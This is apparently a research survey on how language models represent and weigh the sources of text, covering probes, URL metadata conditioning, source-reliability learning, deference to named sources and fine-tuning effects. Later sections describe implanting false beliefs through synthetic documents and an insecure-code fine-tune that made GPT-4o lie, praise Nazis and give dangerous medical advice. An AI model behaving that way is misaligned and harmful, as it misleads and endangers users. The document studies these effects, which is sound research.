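However, a patent differs from other documents in subject, vocabulary and layout, and the patent neuron could respond to any of these. Topic is a serious rival explanation, since *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that most of the strongly context-sensitive neurons it found correspond to particular topics. No published probe or SAE feature for a particular website, forum or register appears to have been tested with topic held fixed. This is the most important gap in the evidence on source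 communities. Filling it would require many passages like the four on SQL injection, with a probe trained on some topics and tested on others.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) held the content fixed while changing the register, although it probed for truth rather than for who was writing. A language model rewrote 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual post with words like "lol". A probe trained to recognise correct answers in textbook prose lost on average only 0.095 of its AUC on the other three registers, compared with 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions.

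This result bears on whether Joshi and colleagues' truthful persona was only a formal style. Every register here contained as many wrong answers as right ones, so style could not distinguish them, and the probe still worked. These models represent the truth of a medical claim largely separately from the voice that states it. The result doesn't show whether the voice affects how truthfully a model replies, which was the subject of the earlier experiment.

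### Information that a model has but doesn't use

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) looks for signs of a persona's nationality and repeats Belinkov's warning that an accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information when it writes. The results of some probes may even reflect the probe rather than the model. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from those of trained networks.

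Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared networks fine-tuned to judge whether two academic passages had the same authors, using training data that made topic a poor guide. Probes recovered features of style such as word length and punctuation equally well from all of these networks and from one with no training in authorship. Yet two of the fine-tuned networks, which differed only in how they compared the passages, performed very differently: one placed the right passage among its top 20 results about 12 percent of the time, and the other about 49 percent.

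*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found an even larger gap when six open-weight language models and their chat versions had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two well in chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. When asked directly, many of the models did no better than chance, and some tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Simple word counts did at least as well as the probes, so telling the two kinds of writer apart required nothing beyond word statistics.

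The signal also depended on genre. A probe trained on newspaper articles put the chat messages in the wrong order, because features that suggest an AI in one kind of text can suggest a person in another. Laubrock then fine-tuned a base model with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts among its training examples. Its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, as the news probe's had. These models had no single direction that separated human from AI writers across genres.

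Post-training changed how the models used what they represented. On average, it made them worse at judging authorship. It made several models much better at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", though probes could already separate true statements from false ones in the base models. Laubrock traced these changes by swapping activations between versions of a model. From the middle layers onwards, the changes were mostly in the activations after the text, where the model computes its answer, rather than in those of the text itself.

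The usual reply to doubts about probes is steering. Pushing a model's activations along the Assistant Axis or persona vectors changes what it writes, so these directions affect behaviour, which a pattern that a probe can decode might not do. But this doesn't show that the model moves that way by itself when it reads a CTF writeup, and a strong push may produce activations that no real text would.

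Some SAE features both respond to a kind of person in the text and make the model write like that kind of person. Marks and colleagues describe such features for sarcastic and secretive people, and OpenAI researchers found a comparable one for toxic characters.

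## What happens when the source is written at the top of each document

Probes and neurons show what a model has inferred about an unlabelled text. In metadata conditioning, researchers state the source by putting a label, usually the web address, before each training document and leaving the document unchanged. If they train one model with the labels and another without, on the same documents, their training differs only in the labels.

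*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to weigh the two sources, just as it weighs speakers in the mixture formula. A few casual sentences can shift the weight towards Reddit and change the text that follows. A label identifies the source, which makes the weights unnecessary. In the invented SQL injection example, the model gave "flag" a probability of about 14 percent because it was not certain that it was reading a CTF writeup. A label naming a CTF site would raise this to 20 percent, and a textbook's label would cut it to 0.1 percent.

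For an ideal predictor, the total saving in prediction error over the rest of the document is

> H(rest | text so far) − H(rest | text so far, source) ≤ H(source | text so far)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With weights of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07 on the three sources, the right-hand side is about 1.1 bits, roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question, spread over the whole remaining page. So a label that only identifies the source can't make a well-trained model much better at predicting long documents. If labels improve a model by more than this, they must be changing what it learns.

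### Control codes

The method is older than chat assistants. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every passage began with a control code for its source. The sources included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit communities.

Users could then keep a prompt fixed and change the code. The model continued "My neighbor is" with a complaint about rude neighbours under the code for a relationships forum, and with a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under the code for a legal forum. Both continuations are laid out like Reddit posts, so the code controlled more than layout. But the two forums discuss different problems, which is enough to explain why the continuations differ.

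For one part of the collection, the code was the page's full web address. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. With 2007 in the address, the model wrote about Bush and Blair; with 2014, about Obama and Cameron; and with 2018, about Trump and May.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to ask which source a text resembles. They gave every source the same prior, because the real proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the top three sources were forums on legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three were forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. When they removed the full stop from that sentence, a forum for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy forum dropped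 out of the top three.

The science forum's place on that list matters for the speaker view because Keskar and colleagues' method finds where a sentence is likely to occur, not who would believe it. They point out that competing claims often appear in the same places, presumably because people quote what they dispute.

### Addresses for most of training

CTRL always needs a code. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method for training a model that also works without one. MeCo puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then uses the documents alone for the last 10 percent. The model is never trained to predict the domain name itself.

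MeCo needs its stage of training without addresses. A model of 1.6 billion parameters that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when tested without them. Ordinary training gave 55.7 percent and MeCo 56.7 percent, all on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo, which therefore used a third less data. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and a gain of one point is small. But they also found gains at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and with two other collections of web text, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

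The addresses also gave users a way to steer the finished model. Gao and colleagues gave the model test questions without worked examples and put one of two real addresses before them. One address belonged to 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Address before the question | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
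|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from the improvement with Fact Monster's address, since 4chan's barely lowered them. Fact Monster is a trivia site full of short factual questions with correct answers, so its address may simply have cued the format of the test. The scores therefore don't establish that the model answers as a careless poster when given 4chan's address and as a well-informed editor when given Fact Monster's.

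Gao and colleagues also invented a web address for each test, such as a site called "fact quiz master" for the science questions. In tests with worked examples, these addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the ordinary model gained only 0.1 points. The sites did not appear in training, so the model must have generalised from the words in their names.

"Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training" used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of 4,096 passages each from MeCo and an ordinary model, with and without Wikipedia's address at the start. The address made both models less toxic, especially MeCo. MeCo with the address was several times less toxic than the ordinary model without it. This is useful, but encyclopedia articles seldom contain insults, whoever writes them, so a model that had learned only Wikipedia's topics and format would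 show the same improvement.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests why labels help during training. They replaced each domain name with a random string, so that pages from one site still shared a label but the label meant nothing. The average was again 56.7 percent. The model evidently benefits from labels that show which documents belong together, even if they don't show what kind of site the documents come from. Labels that another model wrote from each page's content, such as "technology leader biography", gave an average of 56.6 percent, so grouping by source has no clear advantage over grouping by subject.

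### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*) compared three kinds of label on educational web pages: the full URL, a score for educational quality, and WebOrganizer's topic and format classes. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and left the label blank for a random tenth of the text, instead of saving the unlabeled text for the end of training.

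Only the web address sped up training. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the score an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. The benefit appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples, where the model with addresses finished with an average of 47.8 percent and the ordinary model with 46.7. Without examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7 percent. Quality scores and topic and format labels didn't help in either case, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit.

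Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software might explain this. The educational pages in their collection had already passed a quality filter, so web addresses may have added less information about quality. The benefit of stating a source is less reliable than the original result suggests.

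The labels that didn't speed up training could still guide the output. For this, Fan and colleagues exaggerated the label's influence by adjusting the score that the model gives each possible next token:

> guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

When γ is 0, the label has no effect. At 1, the model uses the label normally, and higher values exaggerate the label's effect. With γ at 1.5 and a label for health articles, GPT-4o rated the continuations of 50 medical prompts 9.07 out of 10, compared with 8.01 without the label. The same procedure did not improve an ordinary model. At higher values of γ, a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty led one model to write that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of "his taste in makeup".

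The address also changed how the model completed "Paris is known for". Under a medical news site's address, the model praised the city's doctors and wrongly credited Paris with the discovery of insulin, so it matched the site's subject matter but not its accuracy. Under the New York Times address, it gave a numbered list of plain statements. Under a Reddit address, it became chatty and spoke directly to the reader, which sounds most like a change of speaker.

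*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up later that year, tested more detailed labels and separate parts of the URL. The more detailed quality score had two digits instead of one, and a language model wrote the topic and format labels freely instead of choosing them from a list. Fan and colleagues also put the same five new tokens before each text, so the tokens carried no information about the document.

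| Label before the text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1% |
| Page path only | 46.9% |
| None | 46.7% |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Opening characters only, shared by nearly all addresses | 46.6% |

Topic and quality labels can help if they are detailed enough. Models trained with either the address or the fine-grained quality score matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens, and fine-grained topic and format labels led to the same result after 80 billion. Using the address and the fine-grained quality score together sped up early learning but brought no lasting benefit.

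The site name is the part of the address that best identifies a source community, and the path after it usually describes the topic. Neither was as useful as the whole address. The site name scored only 0.1 points higher than the five meaningless tokens, which carry no information about where a page came from. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with a document's quality, so it may have used them as extra working space for judging quality. At least some of the gain from labels may also come from this extra space and have little to do with the source.

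The path probably explains why full addresses made the training text easier to predict. It often contains a short summary of the page, and Fan and colleagues think the model copied words from it. Those words give information about the content, so the limit of about one bit for naming one of three sources does not apply.

They then used probes to test whether labels had changed what the models represent. One probe predicted which of 13 *Guardian* writers wrote an article, using the model's activations after at most 100 tokens. In an intermediate layer, the probe worked best on models trained with addresses or with fine topic and format labels, and worst on the model trained without labels. Putting the address after the document, so that the model had to predict it, also improved the representations of authorship and quality, though it barely raised the test average.

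This is the best evidence in these studies that learning about sources makes a model represent writers more clearly. All 13 writers worked for one newspaper, so the probe could not tell them apart by recognising the publication. It could still have used each writer's favourite subjects, which is more plausible because topic labels helped as much as addresses. The probe identified the writers perfectly in the later layers, so labels seem to affect how early the information appears more than whether the model has it.

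### Why labels can make a model worse at guessing

If a label always identifies the source, training rewards a model less for learning to infer the source from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial languages, where they knew the hidden source of every text.

The training texts came from context-free grammars. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with two or three others. Each text went through five rounds of replacement, with two possible sets of rules for each round, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible sources. Half of the texts began with a label that gave the rules for the first one, three or five rounds, and the other half had blanks there. A comparison model was trained with blanks at the start of every text.

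Higuchi and colleagues then removed the labels and probed whether the models could infer the rules. After five symbols, the comparison model could infer them to some extent, while models trained with labels for three or five rounds were near chance. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the difference had disappeared.

They also asked each model to complete an unlabelled text, and counted how often the result obeyed the rules:

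| Rounds labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Labels for three rounds greatly reduced performance when the prompt had five symbols, but helped when it had ten or more. Labels for all five rounds never gave a clear advantage, even with long prompts.

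The following example shows how this can happen, using invented numbers throughout. Suppose a corpus contains only SQL textbooks and CTF writeups, and a continuation counts as correct only if the model identifies the source and then writes well in that source's style. A model trained with labels has practised each style separately, so it writes well 90 percent of the time once it knows the source. A model trained without labels has had to separate the styles by itself, so it writes well only 80 percent of the time once it knows the source, but it has had more practice at guessing the source.

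| Prompt | Training | Identifies source | Writes correctly, given source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The query" | With labels | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| "The query" | Without labels | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| A full page | With labels | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| A full page | Without labels | 99% | 80% | 79% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between inferring the label and predicting the text once the label is known. Given only two words, the model trained with labels loses more by guessing the source badly than it gains by predicting the text well. A full page makes the source obvious, so only how well the model predicts the text matters.

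But if the models trained with labels were so much less certain of the source after five symbols, they should have been worse at predicting the next one. Yet Higuchi and colleagues measured an average prediction error of 0.887 at that position for all four models, and the models hardly differed at any other position tested. The researchers suggest that the gains and losses balance out, but it would be surprising if they balanced so exactly at every length. The models trained with labels may instead represent the source in a form that a simple probe can't read.

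The pattern resembles the results on real web pages. Fan and colleagues found that addresses helped when the prompt contained five worked examples but not when it contained none, although worked examples add information about the task as well as length. The *Guardian* probe read up to 100 tokens, which may have been enough to avoid the problem with short prompts. So labels could help a model infer who wrote a long forum post but make its guess about the author of a one-line comment worse.

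### What else an address contains

An address can identify a site's topic, quality, format, country and community at once. Adding it can help a model by removing uncertainty about any of these, so an improvement doesn't show which one mattered. Wettig and colleagues' classifier recognised formats better when it had the address, and in Fan and colleagues' experiments, detailed quality or topic labels gave much of the address's benefit. These results are consistent with the view that source means topic, format and quality, but they don't rule out a speaker variable, because a model that infers who is writing would also benefit from knowing where a page came from. Tags that mark sources as reliable also raise the question of which claims a model learns to treat as true.

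Labels are now used beyond small experiments. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large open model, each training example began with a readable label giving its content type, language, subject area and source. This label again combines several properties, while other work in 2026 has focused on narrower labels.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news, with or without the address, country and continent before each article. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, supplying first one country and then another. A model passed a pair if its preference moved to the right answer for each country. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels passed 24.1 percent of the pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for the model trained without them. At 1 billion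 parameters, the rates were 7.8 and 6.0 percent.

Both models received the country at test time, so the difference comes from training. The gain is small and rests on one training run per model. But it concerns what a model treats as true in a particular place, which is closer to a writer's point of view than a general test score is. Even so, a model could name the right country's census agency without representing a journalist at all.

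The address alone produced most of the improvement in predicting news text, and adding the country and continent changed little. Labels also couldn't replace missing text. When the researchers left out one continent's articles, the models predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels.

Castillo and colleagues used a different and much more detailed kind of label. They labeled each stretch of training text with the SAE features it activated in another model, grouped into 844 units. Their model receives the labels through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. It was easier to steer than comparable open models and more resistant to adversarial prompts. This supports the idea that a stated property can override what the model would infer from the text. But the labels describe the upcoming text, so a label for sarcasm means that the text will be sarcastic, not necessarily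 that the writer is a sarcastic person.

Labels for individual authors would be a more direct test, but no comparable study seems to exist. A newspaper archive would work well because many of its journalists cover the same subjects in the same format under the same editors. If adding a journalist's name moved the model's predictions on subjects the journalist had not yet covered closer to what the journalist later wrote, topic and format could not easily explain the change.

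## Whether models learn to believe some sources more than others

A label at the top of a document can change how a model writes, and it might also change which of the document's claims the model later treats as true. During training, a model might learn more from one source than from another, and the difference would stay in its parameters. A trained model might also defer to whatever source a prompt names, which requires no new learning and lasts only for that conversation. In both cases, researchers measure a model's belief in a claim by the extent to which it answers related questions as though the claim were true.

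### Random tags as sources

Real sources differ in topic, style and reliability all at once. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, avoided this problem by using random six-character strings as sources. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. A random alias replaced each person's name, and a "definition" linked the two. If the tag was "qwerty", a definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The experiment had three steps:

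1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the other tag never agreed with them.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. Both tags were now equally accurate.
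3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant. It held across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, and was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not simply memorised one kind better. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

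Topic and format can't explain this result, because the definitions differed only in their tags. But the tags explicitly marked the source, so the model didn't have to infer who was writing.

The researchers also tested imperfectly reliable tags. When tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored them. When tags were 95 percent reliable, a source's record could outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim. The model absorbed the good source's occasional false definitions more than the bad source's occasional true ones, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones.

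The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also depended on word order, appearing consistently only when the person's name came last. When the alias followed the name, the model learned little from either source. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

When asked for names, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen in the first stage, than on those with the reliable tag. The order reversed when the researchers combined the two stages into one, and they could not explain why. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that a model learns less from a source that has been wrong than from one that has been right, but not that it learns more from a source that has been right than from an unfamiliar one.

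### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients. Let *g_D* be the gradient of the model's prediction error on a definition, and *g_Q* the gradient of its error on a related question. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question by approximately

> −η (g_D · g_Q)

When the two gradients point the same way, their dot product is large, and learning the definition also improves the answer. When the dot product is near zero, the model can learn the definition's wording without answering any better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients were better aligned for the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on the definitions they measured.

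One hypothesis is that training on small batches of examples encourages this alignment. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost vanished when each training step used nearly the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else, so the test is inconclusive.

The other explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns to retrieve only one kind. In the simplest version of this explanation, the model would recall the tag when it answers and use the fact only if the tag was reliable. The evidence is against this version, because in the standard word order the model favoured the reliable source even though a linear probe on its activations during a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. A source's reliability may therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a readable record of where the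 fact came from.

### Agreement and repetition

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained a description with no source that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 did.

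When TechNews was correct on half of the 40 chatbots, the model gave its version 60 percent of the time. When TechNews was correct on 75, 90 and 100 percent of them, the model gave its version 92, 100 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. At 75 percent reliability, then, the model nearly always gave the better outlet's version, rather than following each outlet in proportion to its record.

The model only had to recall a description, not act on it. Berglund and colleagues also asked it to behave the way the more reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive.

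In both studies, a source was "reliable" if it agreed with other training text. A model learning from text has few other ways to judge a source, but text can agree and still be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look reliable by this standard if enough documents repeat them.

Repetition affects what a model learns even when no claim is false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact they stored. They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk by including biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the models to learn anything about them. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, capacity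 fell by a factor of three.

The researchers then put one special token before every useful biography. With 100 exposures, the loss was now only a factor of two, and with 300 it disappeared. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. It worked without anyone telling the model that it marked the better text. Junk that repeated the lives of only 1,000 people did no harm, even without the token.

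This could help explain why labeling text with its web address sometimes speeds up training. But the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones. The token marked facts that would come up again, so the result is about what a model stores rather than which of two conflicting claims it accepts.

### False documents in larger models

These experiments used models far weaker than current ones. More recent work uses synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

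One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned models used such claims in practical tasks, like writing oven software, and defended them in debates with another model. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were harder to implant.

The researchers also changed how credible the documents looked. One version attributed claims to well-known people and institutions, another to convincing invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes did not affect belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

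The result is compatible with the experiments with tags. All the documents in a set supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. Belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may have been enough to hide any effect of credibility. Still, if pretraining had taught the model to learn much more from reputable institutions, removing every institution should have made some difference.

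The variety of documents had a clearer effect. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, increasing their variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at using the claim in indirect reasoning. A model may connect a fact to more of its knowledge when the fact appears in many genres, regardless of the authors' standing.

### Marking a claim as false

A text can also say outright that a claim is untrue. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with questions that asked for a name, but not when tested with questions about the person's life, such as the country they lived in. Perhaps the model learned nearly the same thing from the denial as from the assertion, or perhaps neither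 had much effect on its answers to those questions.

Slocum and colleagues instead gave the warning after training, telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered belief only slightly. The same warning lowered belief substantially when the false claim came from a system prompt rather than from training. A model can evidently drop a claim it accepted from a prompt much more easily than one it learned in training.

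Their documents also all began with the same tag, because without the tag and the added web pages, the model kept mentioning the false claim in unrelated conversations. Together, the two measures limited where the model brought up the claim, but the model still believed it in chats where no tag appeared.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a closer attempt to tie a belief to its context. The researchers placed a block stating the false fact before each training document. The resulting belief was stronger than one from a prompt alone but weaker than one from ordinary document training, and the model abandoned it under sustained argument. It may have been weaker than in ordinary training partly because the researchers kept only 200 to 500 documents for each fact, compared with the 10,000 used in ordinary training.

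It is hard to say when any of this amounts to belief. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief may be role-play or depend on context. It suggests that a belief's stability across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, and less on how the model acquired it.

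Slocum and colleagues' probe results fit that suggestion. In a smaller model, a probe could separate most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed the most plausible ones. The probe partly relied on features for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. The probe may also have picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web text.

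### When the prompt names a source

Tests of deference leave the model's parameters alone and change only the source in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or thing. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers asked which detail was right, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table, and calculated

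> preference = p(answer A with sources) − p(answer A without sources)

Each pair appeared in both orders, so a tendency to choose the first table would cancel out. Writing style could not affect the result because all the information was in tables.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

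Repetition could reverse the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Two different users with separate, identical tables produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced only 6. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people named as sources. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

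In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), Bajaj and Tiganj tested whether a source could sway models on questions they could answer themselves. They gave four chat models yes-or-no questions and added that nine friends, nine experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was wrong half the time. On reading comprehension, the models agreed with wrong answers from experts 37 percent of the time and with wrong answers from other language models 16 percent of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 64 and 39 percent. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

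These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026) counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint. Its audit covers 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. The table gives the percentage of those correct answers that each model abandoned for a particular wrong option when the prompt said that a source had chosen that option. The last three columns are for a source that is correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time.

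| Model | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |

When results are pooled across models, a subject expert changed 41.1 percent of the correct answers, and a majority of people changed 12.5 percent. The smaller figures in the table are less certain because Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often a model switches to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. The models also had to answer immediately, and might defer less if they could reason first.

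Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The models had no way to know that the researchers had invented the expert's answer, and their accuracy was 84.9 percent when the expert was right, compared with 49.9 percent after an irrelevant sentence.

### How much a source should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging deference. Suppose a question has four options and a source is correct with probability *r*, choosing at random among the wrong options otherwise. If the source picks option D, the odds that D is correct should change by a factor of

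> r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r)

At 90 percent reliability, the factor is 27. At 25 percent, it is 1, so the source's choice should make no difference. At zero percent, it is 0, so the model should rule out D.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests these cases on a Gemma and a Qwen model. Both moved substantially towards the option the source had picked, even when the prompt said the source was right 25 percent of the time or never. So part of what looks like trust in a source is a response to the mere mention of an answer. In the audit, the near-constant results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation, whereas Gemma-4-31B clearly responded to the stated reliability.

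A reliability label may also change a model's verdict when it should change only the model's confidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check against web evidence, with each source labeled high or low trust. They then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. The models' confidence and their requests for further evidence nearly always changed in the appropriate direction, but the swap also changed between 4 and 23 percent of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which a cautious fact-checker could defend, but some were from "supported" to "refuted".

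This kind of deference could come from pretraining or post-training. Schuster and colleagues think models pick it up from human attitudes in their training text, while Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that post-training may reward models for going along with the prompt. Su and colleagues showed that post-training can at least strengthen it. After reinforcement learning on fact-checking, an 8-billion-parameter model changed 15.0 percent of its verdicts, up from 10.5 percent, although trust was not part of the reward.

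The increase in changed verdicts came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information". Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. They should have become more common if the models had learned to treat a low-trust label as a sign of falsehood, much as Pythia learned the meaning of a random tag. The models could have learned this because every claim with a low-trust source in their training data happened to be false.

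A model that follows a poor source may have misjudged it, or may have judged it correctly and followed it anyway. Schuster and colleagues found signs of the second problem when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source but had favored the other when choosing between tables. Learn2Discern, a 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, separates the two problems by attributing altered answers to real news sites with independent reliability scores. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that even an accurate score for a whole site is limited, because a source can be credible about one kind of claim and not another.

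## Whether fine-tuning on one kind of text brings in the rest of its writer

If fine-tuning selects a writer, a model that learns one of that writer's traits should also show others that appear nowhere in the examples. When Joshi and colleagues trained for truthfulness, they tested only whether that trait carried over to new questions. The experiments below test for traits of a different kind from the one in the training data.

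### Insecure code, and the same code for a class

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers containing security holes that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

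On the speaker view, someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's software is probably hostile or reckless in other ways too. The model might instead have learned only that its answers should be bad. Betley and colleagues trained two more models to find out what caused the change. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

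The teaching version comes closest in this literature to holding a text fixed while changing its writer. The training answers have the same topic, layout and flaws as before. Only the request differs, and it changes what sort of assistant would give that answer. If only the answers' topic, format and quality mattered, the two models should have turned out alike.

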